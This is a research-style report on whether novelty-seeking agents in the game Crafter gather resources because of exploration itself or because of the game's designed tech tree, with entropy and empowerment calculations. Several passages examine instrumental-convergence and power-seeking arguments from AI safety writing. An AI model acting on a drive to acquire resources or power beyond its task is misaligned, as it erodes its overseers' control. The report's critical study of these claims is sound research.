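# Designed tech trees and gated progress as a confound for emergent resource-seeking

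## The claim that exploring agents seek resources, and the objection from game design

Crafter is a small survival game, modelled on Minecraft, for testing artificial agents. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced the game and reported results for two kinds of agent trained in it without any reward for playing well. Their training signal favoured only unfamiliar or informative situations and did not refer to wood. These agents collected wood in 49.6% and 46.8% of their episodes (an episode is one life, or 10,000 steps if the agent survives that long), compared with 24.4% for an agent that acted at random.

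One could infer from such results that exploration alone produces resource-seeking, since an agent whose only goal is to find something new starts to gather materials, make tools and stay alive. Resource-seeking here means a tendency to acquire resources across many goals and environments, including those where no particular rule requires it. The objection is that Crafter's rules make wood the way to new content. A player needs wood to place a table, a table to make a pickaxe, and a pickaxe to collect stone and reach whatever lies beyond. An agent in such a game cannot see much that is new without gathering wood, so the gathering may reflect the game's rules more than anything about exploration.

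### Basic terms

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its environment, acts and receives a numerical reward, and it gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Extrinsic reward comes from the agent's task, such as the score in a video game. Intrinsic reward is computed by the agent from its own experience. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) used prediction error as intrinsic reward, so the agent received more reward the worse it predicted the next observation. In this report, a reward-free agent is one that learns only from intrinsic reward.

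Hafner's two agents, RND and Plan2Explore, were of this type. RND (random network distillation) rewards an agent for observations on which a trained network still poorly predicts the output of a fixed random network. These tend to be observations the agent has rarely encountered. Plan2Explore uses a learned model of the world to plan towards outcomes predicted to be informative.

Coverage means how many different states an agent visits, and how evenly. State entropy puts a number on it. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, who compared children, adults and trained agents in Crafter, compute it as

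H(S) = −Σ p(s) log p(s),

where p(s) is the share of all visits that went to state s. With logarithms to base 2, an agent that divides its visits evenly among four states has an entropy of 2 bits. One that spends 97% of its visits in a single state and 1% in each of the other three has about 0.24 bits.

The entropy of an agent's state visits depends on the state representation, the features that the agent or experimenter uses to tell states apart. If an agent visits ten spots equally often and the representation includes only location, the entropy is 3.3 bits. If the representation also includes inventory, and the agent carries from zero to three pieces of wood, each amount equally often at each spot, the entropy rises to 5.3 bits, although the agent visits no new spots.

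Unlike entropy, which measures variety, empowerment measures an agent's influence on the next state. It is the maximum information that the agent's actions can carry about that state, written max I(S′; A | s), where the maximum is over all ways of choosing among the actions. A player whose actions change nothing has zero empowerment, and a player with four actions that lead with certainty to four different states has 2 bits.

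A tech tree is the designed order in which a player can obtain items and tools, each requiring earlier ones. In Crafter, a player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond, and making one requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron. A gate is a rule that lets an agent reach new states only if it has a certain item, tool or level of health. Health is a gate in Crafter because a player whose health reaches zero restarts in a newly generated world with an empty inventory. Acquisition means collecting, making or holding items for any reason.

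Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, which says that certain intermediate ends raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so a broad spectrum of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) describes the hypothesis as the claim that gaining power and resources is the best way to achieve most objectives. Reward-free agents are relevant because novelty is a nearly empty goal, which specifies no object or task. If an agent with that goal still ends up with a full inventory, acquisition begins to look like a consequence of having goals at all.

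### Where the objection comes from

The researchers who first linked novelty to game progress did not mean the link as a criticism. *Experience enrichment based task independent reward model* (Xu, 2017) proposed a reward that would fit any task. A neural network learns a compressed map of the short sequences of actions and observations the agent has experienced so far. The reward for a new sequence is one divided by the estimated density of earlier experience at that place on the map, so rarer experience gets a higher reward.

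Xu reported no experiment but expected such an agent to learn certain computer games without access to the score. Xu reasoned that designers often put new sights in the next level, so an agent has to win the present level to reach them, and predicted that it would learn to "make use of different kinds of resources to survive" along the way. Xu also held that games introduce new experiences level by level in imitation of human life, in which experience grows richer as people grow up. On that view, the design of games is a reason to expect the same behaviour elsewhere, whereas critics now draw the opposite conclusion from it.

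In the same discussion, Xu also noted that even if the next level looked just like the last, the score on the screen would be different, and that this alone might bring a little reward. This is relevant to Crafter because the image the agent receives includes the player's inventory, so collecting a piece of wood changes the image even before the wood unlocks anything.

Deepak Pathak and colleagues gave a related explanation in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). Their agent learned to cross more than 30% of the first level of a Super Mario game, and to kill or dodge enemies, with no reward from the game. They suggest that it may have learned to deal with enemies in order to reach new parts of the game, since dying confines it to a small part where novelty soon runs out.

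Burda and colleagues then ran curiosity-driven agents in 54 environments, most of them Atari games, and were surprised to find that the game score often rose even though the agents never received it. They tentatively suggested that game designers are very good at setting up curricula that guide people through a task, so the search for novelty in human-designed environments often aligns with the score. This explanation is plausible, but it remains a conjecture because they cited works on game design without comparing any game to a version that lacked the curriculum.

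Burda and colleagues' explanation of why novelty matches points is also narrower than the objection that grew out of it. To extend it to materials and tools, a critic has to add that designers ration new content through items as well as levels. That holds for Crafter and some Atari games, but not for Breakout, the example Burda and colleagues use, which has no inventory.

### Game results in the safety literature

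Writers on AI risk have cited these results as examples of instrumental convergence. Turner and colleagues cite the Atari work right after Bostrom's thesis, to illustrate that avoiding death helps an agent both complete the game and satisfy its curiosity. In the next sentence they discuss the hypothesis that most advanced agents will have incentives to resist deactivation and acquire resources. None of their theorems depends on the Atari example.

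The example is a rather thin illustration of Bostrom's thesis, which requires a wide range of goals and situations. It covers only two goals, completing a game and satisfying curiosity, and designers may have made these coincide if Burda and colleagues are right. It also covers only one sort of situation, a game that sends a dead player back to a familiar start. Finally, it concerns survival and has no direct bearing on resources.

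Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use the example of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game with keys, swords, torches and amulets. They argue that for most ways of assigning reward to the final screen, the best policy leaves the first room, because far more screens, point totals and inventory layouts are possible outside it than inside. The options being counted here are content that designers put into the game. How much such arguments predict is also disputed. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least an element of truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks it may have limited predictive use.

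*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws a stronger conclusion from OpenAI's hide-and-seek game. It presents the agents as proof that reinforcement learning has already produced instrumental goals, including tool use, and reasons that more intelligent agents might also pursue power and resources. These agents had a task, so they are not evidence about exploration alone. As with the Crafter agents, their designers had put objects in the world.

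*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) uses the curiosity results for nearly the opposite purpose. It argues that an agent driven by novelty learns to avoid death only because restarting the level is "boring", and that such a motive cannot ensure safe behaviour. This reading is closer to what Burda and colleagues reported, since it makes the agent's avoidance of death depend on what happens after it dies.

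The general inference is still current. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) comes close to it by claiming that curiosity creates pressure for an agent to expand its capabilities. The argument starts from a theory that defines curiosity as interest in patterns the agent can currently learn to predict better. Such an agent may gain from seeing more, doing more and coordinating better with others and with tools. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) treats the Atari result as settled and states that in simpler environments curiosity can make extrinsic reward unnecessary. This is broader than the original finding, because Burda and colleagues also named games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, where a curious agent can do worse than a random one. *GameBoyWorlds* also uses the link between novelty and design by searching stretches of play that end in a highly novel observation for clues to the game's mechanics.

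### Two charges in the word "confound"

A critic who calls gated progress a confound may mean that researchers have made a measurement error by counting acquisition as exploration. Or the critic may mean that the agents do acquire resources, but that this depends on gates that other worlds may lack, so the finding may not generalize. These objections need different evidence, and an experiment can answer one without answering the other.

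Crafter provides considerable support for the measurement objection. Hafner scores agents on 22 achievements and treats the score as a guide to how broadly an agent has explored. Twelve of the achievements require collecting a material or making a tool, and four more require placing something the player already holds. An agent that walked over the whole map without picking anything up would unlock none of these sixteen. A finding that agents with better exploration scores acquire more is therefore partly true by definition.

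Lidayan and colleagues use five exploration scores. Four count achievements, and the fifth is the fraction of the map that the player visits. They report that people with higher achievement scores also had higher state entropy and higher empowerment. Part of that correlation follows from their definition of the state, which consists of what the player is facing, the inventory and any rise in status levels such as food or water, and leaves out movement. A player who gathers more kinds of things therefore passes through more states, even without roaming further. The researchers chose this definition because each episode has a new map, which makes small differences in position meaningless, and because, by their account, every meaningful change that a player controls in Crafter is an achievement anyway. They also warn that their results are sensitive to the state representation.

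The objection about measurement doesn't apply to the wood figure, because Hafner counted wood directly and the comparison doesn't use an exploration score. The figure still calls for caution, because all agents had the same budget of one million steps, so those with fewer episodes had longer ones and more chances in each to find wood. Both reward-free agents also collected saplings less often than the random agent did, which is not what we would expect if they had a general tendency to acquire resources.

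Someone who presses the generalization charge can grant that the novelty signal caused the extra wood and still doubt whether it would do so under other rules. Strictly speaking, the gates are what statisticians call an effect modifier, a condition on which the size of an effect depends, rather than a confounder. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the effect, but here the experimenter assigned the training signals, so the rules of the game had no influence on which agent received which.

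A little notation makes the gap plain. Let A(signal, rules) be the share of episodes in which an agent collects wood. Hafner's results give

A(RND, gated) − A(random, gated) = 49.6 − 24.4 = 25.2 percentage points.

The claim that exploration alone produces resource-seeking also requires A(RND, ungated) − A(random, ungated) to be clearly above zero, where "ungated" means a version of the game in which wood unlocks nothing. Measuring that difference requires changing the game's rules. More training runs in unmodified Crafter cannot provide it, and neither can a better measure of coverage, such as the share of the map visited, because both leave the gates in place.

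Defenders of the inference also reply that the world outside games has gates too. Xu assumed this in 2017, and the comparison of game designers with architects and urban planners also suggests it, since people arrange many of the places where a machine might have to act. If the reply is right, the generalization charge is much weaker for those places. The measurement charge would be unaffected, because it concerns how experimenters score exploration.

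## How games make items the way to new content

The generalization charge depends on how closely a game's rules tie items to new content, and Crafter ties them very closely. A player with an empty inventory can walk, chop trees, drink, fight and sleep, but nearly everything else requires a material or a tool.

### From bare hands to a diamond

The table below follows Crafter's longest chain, using the rules Hafner sets out. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which reports tests of agents in the same game, describes its structure as up to eight levels deep, with stone tools before iron and the diamond last. The right-hand column shows how often expert human players reached each step in 100 games that Hafner recorded.

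| Level | Goal | What it requires | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wood | A tree in front of the player | 100% |
| 2 | Table | Wood | 100% |
| 3 | Wood pickaxe | Wood, with a table nearby | 100% |
| 4 | Stone | Wood pickaxe | 100% |
| 5 | Stone pickaxe | Wood and stone, with a table nearby | 78% |
| 6 | Iron | Stone pickaxe | 53% |
| 7 | Iron pickaxe | Wood, coal and iron, with a table and a furnace nearby | 26% |
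| 8 | Diamond | Iron pickaxe | 12% |

Coal and the furnace are on side branches that rejoin the chain at the iron pickaxe. Mining coal requires a pickaxe, and building a furnace requires stone. The experts collected coal in 86% of their games but placed a furnace in only 32%, so they often had iron and no way to work it. They had read the instructions and practised for several hours, so ignorance of the recipes can't explain much of the decline. The gates explain only part of it, because iron and diamonds are also rare and the player has to stay alive while looking for them.

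Crafter's controls have the same dependence. The game has 17 actions. Four move the player, one does nothing, one is sleep, and one interacts with whatever is in front of the player. The other ten place an object or make a tool, and each has no effect unless the inventory holds the right material. Seven of the ten need wood. Two more, placing a stone and placing a furnace, need stone, which the player can't mine without a wooden tool. The last, planting a sapling, is the only one of the ten that doesn't require the player to collect wood first.

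Crafter's items mainly control what a player can mine and make, and to a lesser degree where the player can go. The player can step onto any flat ground, so much of the map is open from the start. Items open some of the rest. Hafner trained one agent with the game's reward for 50 million steps, and it learned to cross lakes on bridges and to dig tunnels.

### Kinds of gate

A recipe works as a gate because the player has to hold all the ingredients at once, such as the wood, coal and iron for an iron pickaxe. Recipes also make players gather common materials repeatedly, which Hafner lists among the challenges of the game. Diamonds are behind a different kind of gate, a tool requirement, because a player can't collect them without the iron pickaxe. The table and the furnace are workstations, and tool recipes work only near them. A player who has moved away has to walk back or carry enough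 material to build another.

Adventure games often use keys and doors, where reaching one place gives the player an item that opens another. In *Integrating Emergence and Progression*, Dormans (2011) drew a diagram of the items a player must collect in the Forest Temple, a level of *The Legend of Zelda: Twilight Princess*. They include eight monkeys, a master key and a boomerang that works both as a weapon and as a way to open passages. Dormans also sketched a lock that opens only after the player has harvested ten keys, which drain away faster the more of them the player holds. Keys like these are hard to tell apart from a material such as wood.

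Levels can also open new content, without any item. *The Open and the Closed* (Juul, 2002) analyses *EverQuest*, an online role-playing game in which killing a strong enough monster improves a character's skills and eventually raises its level, a number attached to the character. A higher level lets the player take on bigger monsters. In platform games such as the Super Mario titles, "level" means a stage of the game, and finishing one stage opens the next.

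Minecraft's survival mode has all of these. Players turn logs into planks and planks into a crafting table, which most recipes require. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, and an iron pickaxe can mine diamonds, although players must smelt the ore in a furnace before they can make tools from it. A diamond pickaxe can mine obsidian, which players use to build a portal to a separate region called the Nether. There they can find an ingredient for "eyes of ender", which they place in a second portal to open another region, the End. Experience levels control access to the stronger enchantments. Minecraft's items thus open new regions, whereas Crafter's chain ends with a diamond in the same 64-by-64-cell world where it began.

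Creative mode removes most of this gating. It gives players unlimited blocks and other items, lets them fly and break blocks instantly, and turns off hunger and nearly all damage. The portals are still there, but players have the parts from the start. Creative mode removes too much to test the objection, because there is no gathering effort to measure when players already have every item. A fair comparison would keep wood as hard to gather as before and change only what it unlocks.

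### Why designers gate content

Gating progress is partly a way to teach players. Dormans writes that a modern video game usually has more rules and options than most players can take in at once, and that players who meet them all together soon leave for another game. Designers therefore use levels to introduce the rules a few at a time. In *Knytt Stories* and *Robot Wants Kitty*, two small platform games, the player picks up new abilities that act as keys to new areas. A double jump, for example, lets the player cross wider gaps. As the game goes on, the gaps widen and a failed jump has worse consequences.

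Dormans reports the conventional design wisdom that players should usually come across a lock before its key. They can then recognize the key when they see it, and they feel a sense of progress when they get past something that once stopped them. If the keys come first, players can't tell what will matter later and have to pick up everything they find. Dormans cites no experiment for this, but it would explain indiscriminate collecting by the layout of a level, without assuming anything about how much the player likes having things.

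Gates also let designers control how quickly new things appear. *Computational Curiosity* (Wu, 2015) summarizes the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's view that people explore when stimulation is moderate, since too little causes boredom or inaction and too much causes withdrawal. GameSpot's *GDC* (2006) reports a conference talk in which Juul credited the designers Sid Meier and Raph Koster with a similar idea, that players are happiest somewhere between boredom and anxiety. A designer who releases content gradually can keep players in that range for much longer than one who shows them everything at the start.

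Koster's theory of fun connects this to learning, and Togelius (2008) tried to use the connection to evolve complete sets of game rules by computer. This required an automatic estimate of how much fun a person would have with each set, and Togelius based the estimate on learnability. On this view, fun is novelty that the player can learn, so a good game is one that a novice can't win at first but can gradually learn to win. Togelius presents the idea as one interpretation of Koster's theory, or of the curiosity principle of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber.

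The early results did not fit the theory very well. In *Researchers work on procedural fun*, Koster noted that the rule sets with the highest scores were the easiest to win, whereas fun games would lie between easy and impossible. Koster still saw the work as a step towards measures of learnability, and attributed some of the mismatch to details such as starting conditions and time limits.

If the theory is roughly right, Burda and colleagues' conjecture about curricula is less surprising. Designers arrange content so that human players keep meeting things that are new but learnable, and researchers reward curious agents for something close to that, so content arranged for human curiosity would also suit artificial curiosity. The theory doesn't explain why players should need items to reach new content, however. Chess is hard for a novice and rewards years of learning without giving players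 anything to collect.

Juul distinguishes games of emergence from games of progression. In a game of emergence, a few simple rules combine to produce a lot of variety, as in chess and most other board games. In a game of progression, the designer sets the challenges in order, and the player must complete a fixed series of actions to finish. Players may have some freedom to roam, but with "the only interesting experiences to be had in one direction". Juul suggests telling the two apart by the guides people write for them. Games of progression have walkthroughs that list every step, while games of emergence have strategy guides with rules of thumb.

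By that test, Crafter is a mixture. Nobody could write a walkthrough of the map, because each episode has a new map, but the table above is a walkthrough of the tech tree. Juul finds the same combination in *EverQuest*, an open world with quests built into it. The mixture makes Crafter's results easy to misread. An agent in an open world seems free to do anything, so gathering wood looks like a choice, even though the content beyond the first few steps comes in a fixed order.

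Juul also observes that rules can make an outcome nearly certain without mentioning it. No rule in Monopoly states that a player will go bankrupt, yet every game ends that way because the players are trying to win under those rules. Likewise, no rule in Crafter tells an agent to gather wood. A reward-free agent has a novelty signal instead of a wish to win, and its gathering may come from that signal and the rules together.

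Hafner also built the chain because achievements that depend on one another test what the paper calls deep exploration, while independent ones test wide exploration. The benchmark's overlap between exploring and crafting is therefore deliberate.

### Exploration in a game with nothing to collect

Designers can also draw players off the path without items. Gómez-Maureira, Kniestedt and colleagues, in *Level Design Patterns That Invoke Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, built a game called *Shinobi Valley* to test how well this works. The player is a ninja monkey in a valley where a winding path leads to the monkey's master. The game has no enemies, and the researchers deliberately left out most of the usual incentives to explore, such as collectible objects.

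The researchers analysed data from 254 participants, each of whom played one version of the game. The 184 people who played the version with design patterns explored a valley with twelve features away from the path: mountains to climb, patches of fog and dense forest that hid what lay inside, odd arrangements of stones, and caves or trails with no obvious connection to the rest of the valley. The other 70 people got a fairly flat valley with few trees. The researchers also varied whether players received an explicit goal, whether the scenery looked earthly or alien, and whether players had a guaranteed payment. The master was always meditating when the player arrived, so players had to wait up to five minutes, which gave them a second chance to look around.

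The game logged each player's position five times a second. The researchers used these logs to compute the distance from the path and a spatial entropy, which is close to the state entropy defined earlier but counts only location. Players also answered pop-up questions about how curious they felt and which one word described their mood, and they completed a questionnaire at the end.

Before they met the master, players with the patterns went further from the path and spread their movements more widely, which was measured as spatial entropy. The Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, were above 100 for average distance from the path and above 10 for spatial entropy. The entropy result is harder to interpret because entropy rises with playing time as well as with movement, and the patterns also affected how long people took to reach the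 master. During the wait, the patterns still had a strong effect on distance from the path, but the best model of entropy included only payment and the goal.

The goal severely reduced exploration until players reached the master, even though it consisted only of a short message that he was waiting, a brief camera tour of the path and a few signposts. After reaching him, these players generally explored more than players without a goal, perhaps because they had seen less of the valley. Players who scored higher for curiosity on a personality questionnaire did not explore more.

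The *Shinobi Valley* experiment shows that a level's layout can draw people off the path even when there is nothing to gain there, so exploration by human players doesn't depend on items. The responses also suggest what players have come to expect, since 23 people said they had left the path to look for a game element that didn't exist, and 60 mentioned the lack of things to interact with. The experiment can't show how gating affects exploration, because the game contains no gates.

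Gómez-Maureira and colleagues suggest that the patterns raised expectations which the game then disappointed. They say that players with patterns were more likely to mention the lack of interaction, but about a quarter of each group did so (43 of the 184 players with patterns and 17 of the 70 without). Complaints that the game didn't reward exploring fit the suggestion better, since they came from 11 players with patterns and 1 without, but these numbers are small. Average curiosity ratings also fell during play, from 0.71 at the first question to 0.49 at the fifth, on a scale from 0 to 1. However, only 34 people played long enough to answer the fifth question, and the enforced wait had bored many players.

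### What the designer guarantees

The players who searched the fog reasonably assumed that there was something to find. In most games, designers have to make both a gate and the content behind it, and they have little reason to build a gate that leads nowhere. An item also takes effort to draw, program and fit into the rules, so designers seldom add one that has no use. As a result, new items usually lead to new content, and hard-to-get items lead to content that few players have seen. A novelty-seeking agent trained in such games has little chance to learn that an item can be worthless.

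Crafter mostly follows this pattern. In the rules Qi and colleagues wrote out for a language model, the inventory has twelve kinds of item, with a limit of nine of each. Seven kinds lead to further content: wood, stone, coal, iron and the three pickaxes. The limit leaves little room for hoarding, even of useful materials.

The other five kinds are exceptions, at least in the tech tree. The wood, stone and iron swords are weapons against monsters, but no recipe uses them and they open no new material. The player can plant a sapling and later eat its fruit, but the sapling leads to no tool. The diamond takes the longest chain to reach and has no use in the game.

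## Why an agent that seeks new states collects items

The diamond has no use in Crafter, but an agent that seeks new states could still have a reason to collect one, because it has never been in a state with a diamond in its inventory. Items can attract such an agent by giving it access to new places and because having them is itself a new state. Only the first effect depends on gates. The size of each effect depends on how the agent measures novelty, and both can be calculated in a small example with a key and a door.

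### The ceiling on state entropy

An agent without a task can still learn to spread its time over as many states as possible. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) made this an explicit objective in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*. They describe a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by the share of time d(s) it spends in each state s, and look for the policy with the highest state entropy, H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s).

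If an agent can reach N states, H(d) can't exceed log N. The difference between the two is

log N − H(d) = Σ d(s) log(N d(s)).

The right-hand side measures how far d is from an even spread. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the agent spends 1/N of its time in every state. An agent confined to 20 states can therefore have an entropy of at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits. Once it visits those states evenly, it can increase its entropy only by reaching new ones. Doubling the number of reachable states raises the maximum by one bit, whether from 10 to 20 or from one million to two million.

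The agent often can't reach the ceiling because it can't choose d freely. Hazan and colleagues state that under d, the time spent in a state must match how often the game starts the agent there and how often the agent's moves from other states lead there. For instance, if a corridor is the only link between two rooms, the agent has to use it every time it changes rooms, so it may spend more than an even share of its time there.

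The result also depends on how one measures the time an agent spends in each state. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) lists three options: the long-run share of time, a discounted share that gives earlier steps more weight, and the average over an episode of fixed length. The choice makes a large difference when an action can't be undone, such as picking up a key that the agent can't put down.

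### How agents estimate novelty

An agent that learns from images can't simply count its visits, because it hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice. Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, get around this with a method called APT (Active Pre-Training), which uses distances instead of counts. A neural network compresses each image into 15 numbers, which serve as a point z in an abstract space. The agent then compares that point with a sample of its past experience and finds the k nearest points, z₁ to z_k. Its reward is

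r = log(1 + average distance from z to z₁, …, z_k).

The reward is near zero in parts of the space the agent has visited often, where the nearest neighbours are close, and higher in sparse parts, where they are far away. These distances can be used to estimate entropy because they show how densely past experience fills each part of the space. *APS* (2021), which builds on APT, notes that the basic nearest-neighbour estimate approaches the true entropy as the sample grows.

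However, APT estimates the entropy of the compressed points, so an item's value to the agent depends on how the network compresses images. The network learns to place two slightly shifted and recoloured copies of the same image close together, and different images further apart. It might place an image with a wood icon in the inventory far from the same scene without the icon, or very close to it. If the two are very close, the agent gets little reward for the wood itself, although it can still get a reward for whatever the wood leads to. The entropy of the compressed points can also differ from the entropy of the game's states in practice. In Crafter, Lidayan and colleagues found that agents trained with APT had lower state entropy, by their definition of a state, than the other agents they trained.

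RND, one of the two methods that Hafner used, measures novelty by prediction error. Its bonus for an image x is ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖², the squared difference between the outputs of a trained network f̂ and a fixed random network f. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method and tested it on handwritten digits. The error on new examples of a digit fell as the training data included more examples of that digit, so the error can stand in for a count of similar experiences.

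RND also reduces a problem with agents rewarded for failing to predict what happens next. Such an agent can keep tossing a coin, because it never learns to predict the result. With RND, the second network only has to recognize the side that came up, and it soon learns to do this for both sides.

Burda and colleagues plotted the bonus over one episode of Montezuma's Revenge. It rose when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy, lost a life or picked up an object, and it rose especially sharply when the agent touched a torch for the first time. The plot can't show how much of that rise came from the torch itself, because an object can change the screen image in several ways.

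Plan2Explore, Hafner's other method, uses disagreement. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, train five small networks to predict the features of the next image from the current state and action. The bonus is the variance of their predictions:

D(s, a) = (1/(K − 1)) Σ (μₖ − μ̄)²,

where K is the number of networks, μₖ is the prediction of network k and μ̄ is the average prediction. The networks start from different settings and see the data in a different order, so they disagree about unfamiliar situations. As they get more data, their predictions converge, even for random events, where all of them approach the same average outcome. Sekar and colleagues show that this disagreement approximates expected information gain, meaning how much the next observation should teach the agent about the way its world works.

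Plan2Explore also trains its policy on sequences simulated by a learned model of the world, so the agent can aim for states that the model predicts will be new but that it hasn't yet reached. Most novelty methods calculate the bonus only after the agent has reached a state, so they tend to send it back to places that were new last time. In Crafter, wood could become attractive to a Plan2Explore agent because the model's predictions are uncertain a few steps after the agent collects it. The model would first need enough experience with wood to simulate collecting it.

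RND and Plan2Explore do not maximize state entropy exactly, because their bonuses fade as states become familiar, while an entropy maximizer keeps dividing its time among all the states it can reach. But all of these methods give an agent a reason to enter states it has rarely visited, so the number of reachable states matters.

### A key and two rooms

Suppose a game has a start room of 20 cells and a second room of 80 cells, joined by a door that may be locked or open. The start room contains a key, and an agent that takes the key never loses it. Depending on the representation, a state is either the agent's cell alone or the cell together with whether the agent has the key.

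The table below compares the upper bound on entropy for an agent that never takes the key with the upper bound for an agent that may take it.

| Door | Key in the state? | States without taking the key | States if the agent may take it | Ceiling in bits | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Yes | 20 | 120 | 4.32 → 6.91 | 2.58 |
| Locked | No | 20 | 100 | 4.32 → 6.64 | 2.32 |
| Open | Yes | 100 | 200 | 6.64 → 7.64 | 1.00 |
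| Open | No | 100 | 100 | 6.64 → 6.64 | 0 |

The 120 states in the first row are the 20 cells of the start room without the key, the same 20 cells with it, and the 80 cells of the second room, which the agent can enter only with the key. When the door is open and the state includes the key, each of the 100 cells counts twice, once with the key and once without, so the number of states doubles from 100 to 200.

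The whole gain comes from the second room when the door is locked and the key is not in the state, and from the key's novelty when the door is open and the key is in the state. The first row combines these two routes to acquisition. Their gains overlap, so the combined gain is 2.58 bits, less than the 3.32-bit sum of the separate gains.

The overlap makes it hard to say what share of the attraction is due to the gate. Starting from the first row, opening the door lowers the gain by 1.58 bits, which suggests that the gate accounts for a little over 60% of it. Leaving the key out of the state instead lowers the gain by only 0.26 bits, which suggests a share of about 90%. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the key's novelty adds more to the gain when the agent can carry the key through 100 cells than when the key adds only 20 new combinations.

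Crafter and Montezuma's Revenge both resemble the first row. Crafter's items open new content and its images include the inventory, while Montezuma's Revenge shows the number of keys on the screen. Burda and colleagues explain the rising score of their reward-free agents by the first route, since the agents need keys to reach more interesting states in new rooms. That is probably a large part of the explanation, but the key count is visible, so the second route was also available. Researchers can separate the two routes by changing the lock and the representation independently, as a later section describes.

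### Why the gains are upper limits

Once the agent has taken the key, it can't return to the states without the key until the game restarts. To reach the ceiling of 120 states, it has to spend exactly one sixth of its time in the start room before taking the key. With the door open, it has to wait until half its time has passed. Let q be the share of time before the agent takes the key, N₀ the number of states available before, and N₁ the number available after. The highest possible entropy is then

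q log N₀ + (1 − q) log N₁ − q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q).

The first two terms are the averages from each phase, and the last two reflect the variety from having two phases. An agent that takes the key after 1% of its time gains at most 2.38 bits when the door is locked and 0.08 bits when it is open, assuming the state includes the key in both cases.

In a game that never restarts, the early phase eventually makes up a negligible share of the time. By the long-run measure, the agent gains 2.32 bits from taking the key if the door is locked. It gains nothing if the door is open, because it has only exchanged 100 states without the key for 100 states with it. The agent is therefore drawn to a key that opens something under all three ways of counting time, but the attraction of a key that is merely new can disappear.

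Restarts bring some of that attraction back because they return the agent to the states without the key, and it can take the key in some episodes and leave it in others. The novelty bonus in RND works differently because its second network is trained on all the agent's past experience. By the time the agent first takes the key, it has usually seen the rooms without it many times, so images with the key bring a larger bonus for a while, even if the door was open all along. An experimenter who opened the door and looked only at early training might mistake the agent's curiosity about the key for a lasting interest in having it.

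### Gathering and spending

Neither route gives the agent a reason to hold as much as possible. Crafter limits an agent to nine pieces of wood, so its wood counter has ten possible values, from 0 to 9. If the agent spends equal time at each value, the counter contributes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of entropy, and the agent holds 4.5 pieces on average. If the agent gathers nine pieces and keeps them, the counter soon contributes almost nothing because it stays at 9.

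In a game that continues indefinitely, an agent that spreads its time evenly across wood counts must use wood as often as it gathers it, so that it keeps returning to the lower counts. In a game with restarts, the agent can climb slowly from 0 to 9 and lose its inventory when it dies. It gains nothing by staying at 9 in either case. A coverage agent that crafts a table may therefore be seeking the new table, the lower wood count or both.

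Without a limit on the counter, the agent would have some reason to accumulate more, because each new maximum is a new state. But the gain shrinks quickly. The first piece of wood raises the maximum possible entropy by one bit, while extending the range from 0–9 to 0–10 raises it by only 0.14 bits. Even without a limit, an agent that spent equal time at each count would hold only half its maximum on average.

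New inventories could still give an agent a strong reason to collect when there are many kinds of item. Crafter's map has 4,096 cells, or 12 bits of location. If an agent could hold 0 to 9 of each of the twelve kinds of item, there would be a trillion possible inventories, or almost 40 bits. An agent could reach only a tiny fraction of these in one life, since 10,000 steps allow at most 10,000 different states, or 13.3 bits. But removing the gates from Crafter would not necessarily remove the reason to collect, because an agent whose representation kept every inventory distinct could go on finding new ones long after it had seen the map.

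This partly weakens the objection from game design, since an agent may collect items even without the gates. But it adds little support for the claim about resource-seeking, because an agent that seeks new states would have the same reason to change any other visible counter, including a useless one.

### Holding options

Empowerment gives a different reason to acquire things, one closer to what people usually mean by seeking resources. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even if they have no bottle to open at the moment, because it is good to be prepared. Empowerment is an attempt to measure this kind of preparedness. One can also write the earlier formula, max I(S′; A | s), as

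max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)].

The first term is high when the agent could bring about many different outcomes. The second is high when outcomes are random even when the action is known, so subtracting it removes the variety the agent doesn't control. To look further ahead, one replaces the single action with a sequence of n actions and S′ with the state after the last one.

In a world without randomness, empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of different states the agent could be in after n steps (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014, *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*). Empowerment is a property of a state because it depends on what the agent could do from there, even if it never does it, whereas state entropy is a property of a policy because it depends on how the agent actually spends its time. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*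 (2026) makes the same distinction.

For the wood counter, suppose there are no trees nearby, the agent can spend one piece of wood or wait at each step, and empowerment is calculated over nine steps. If the agent holds nine pieces, it could end up with any amount from 0 to 9, so its empowerment is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. If it holds nothing, only one outcome is possible, and its empowerment is zero. An agent that maximizes empowerment therefore gets 3.32 bits at every step by holding nine pieces and never using them, while a coverage agent can get 3.32 bits from this counter only by actually passing through all ten amounts.

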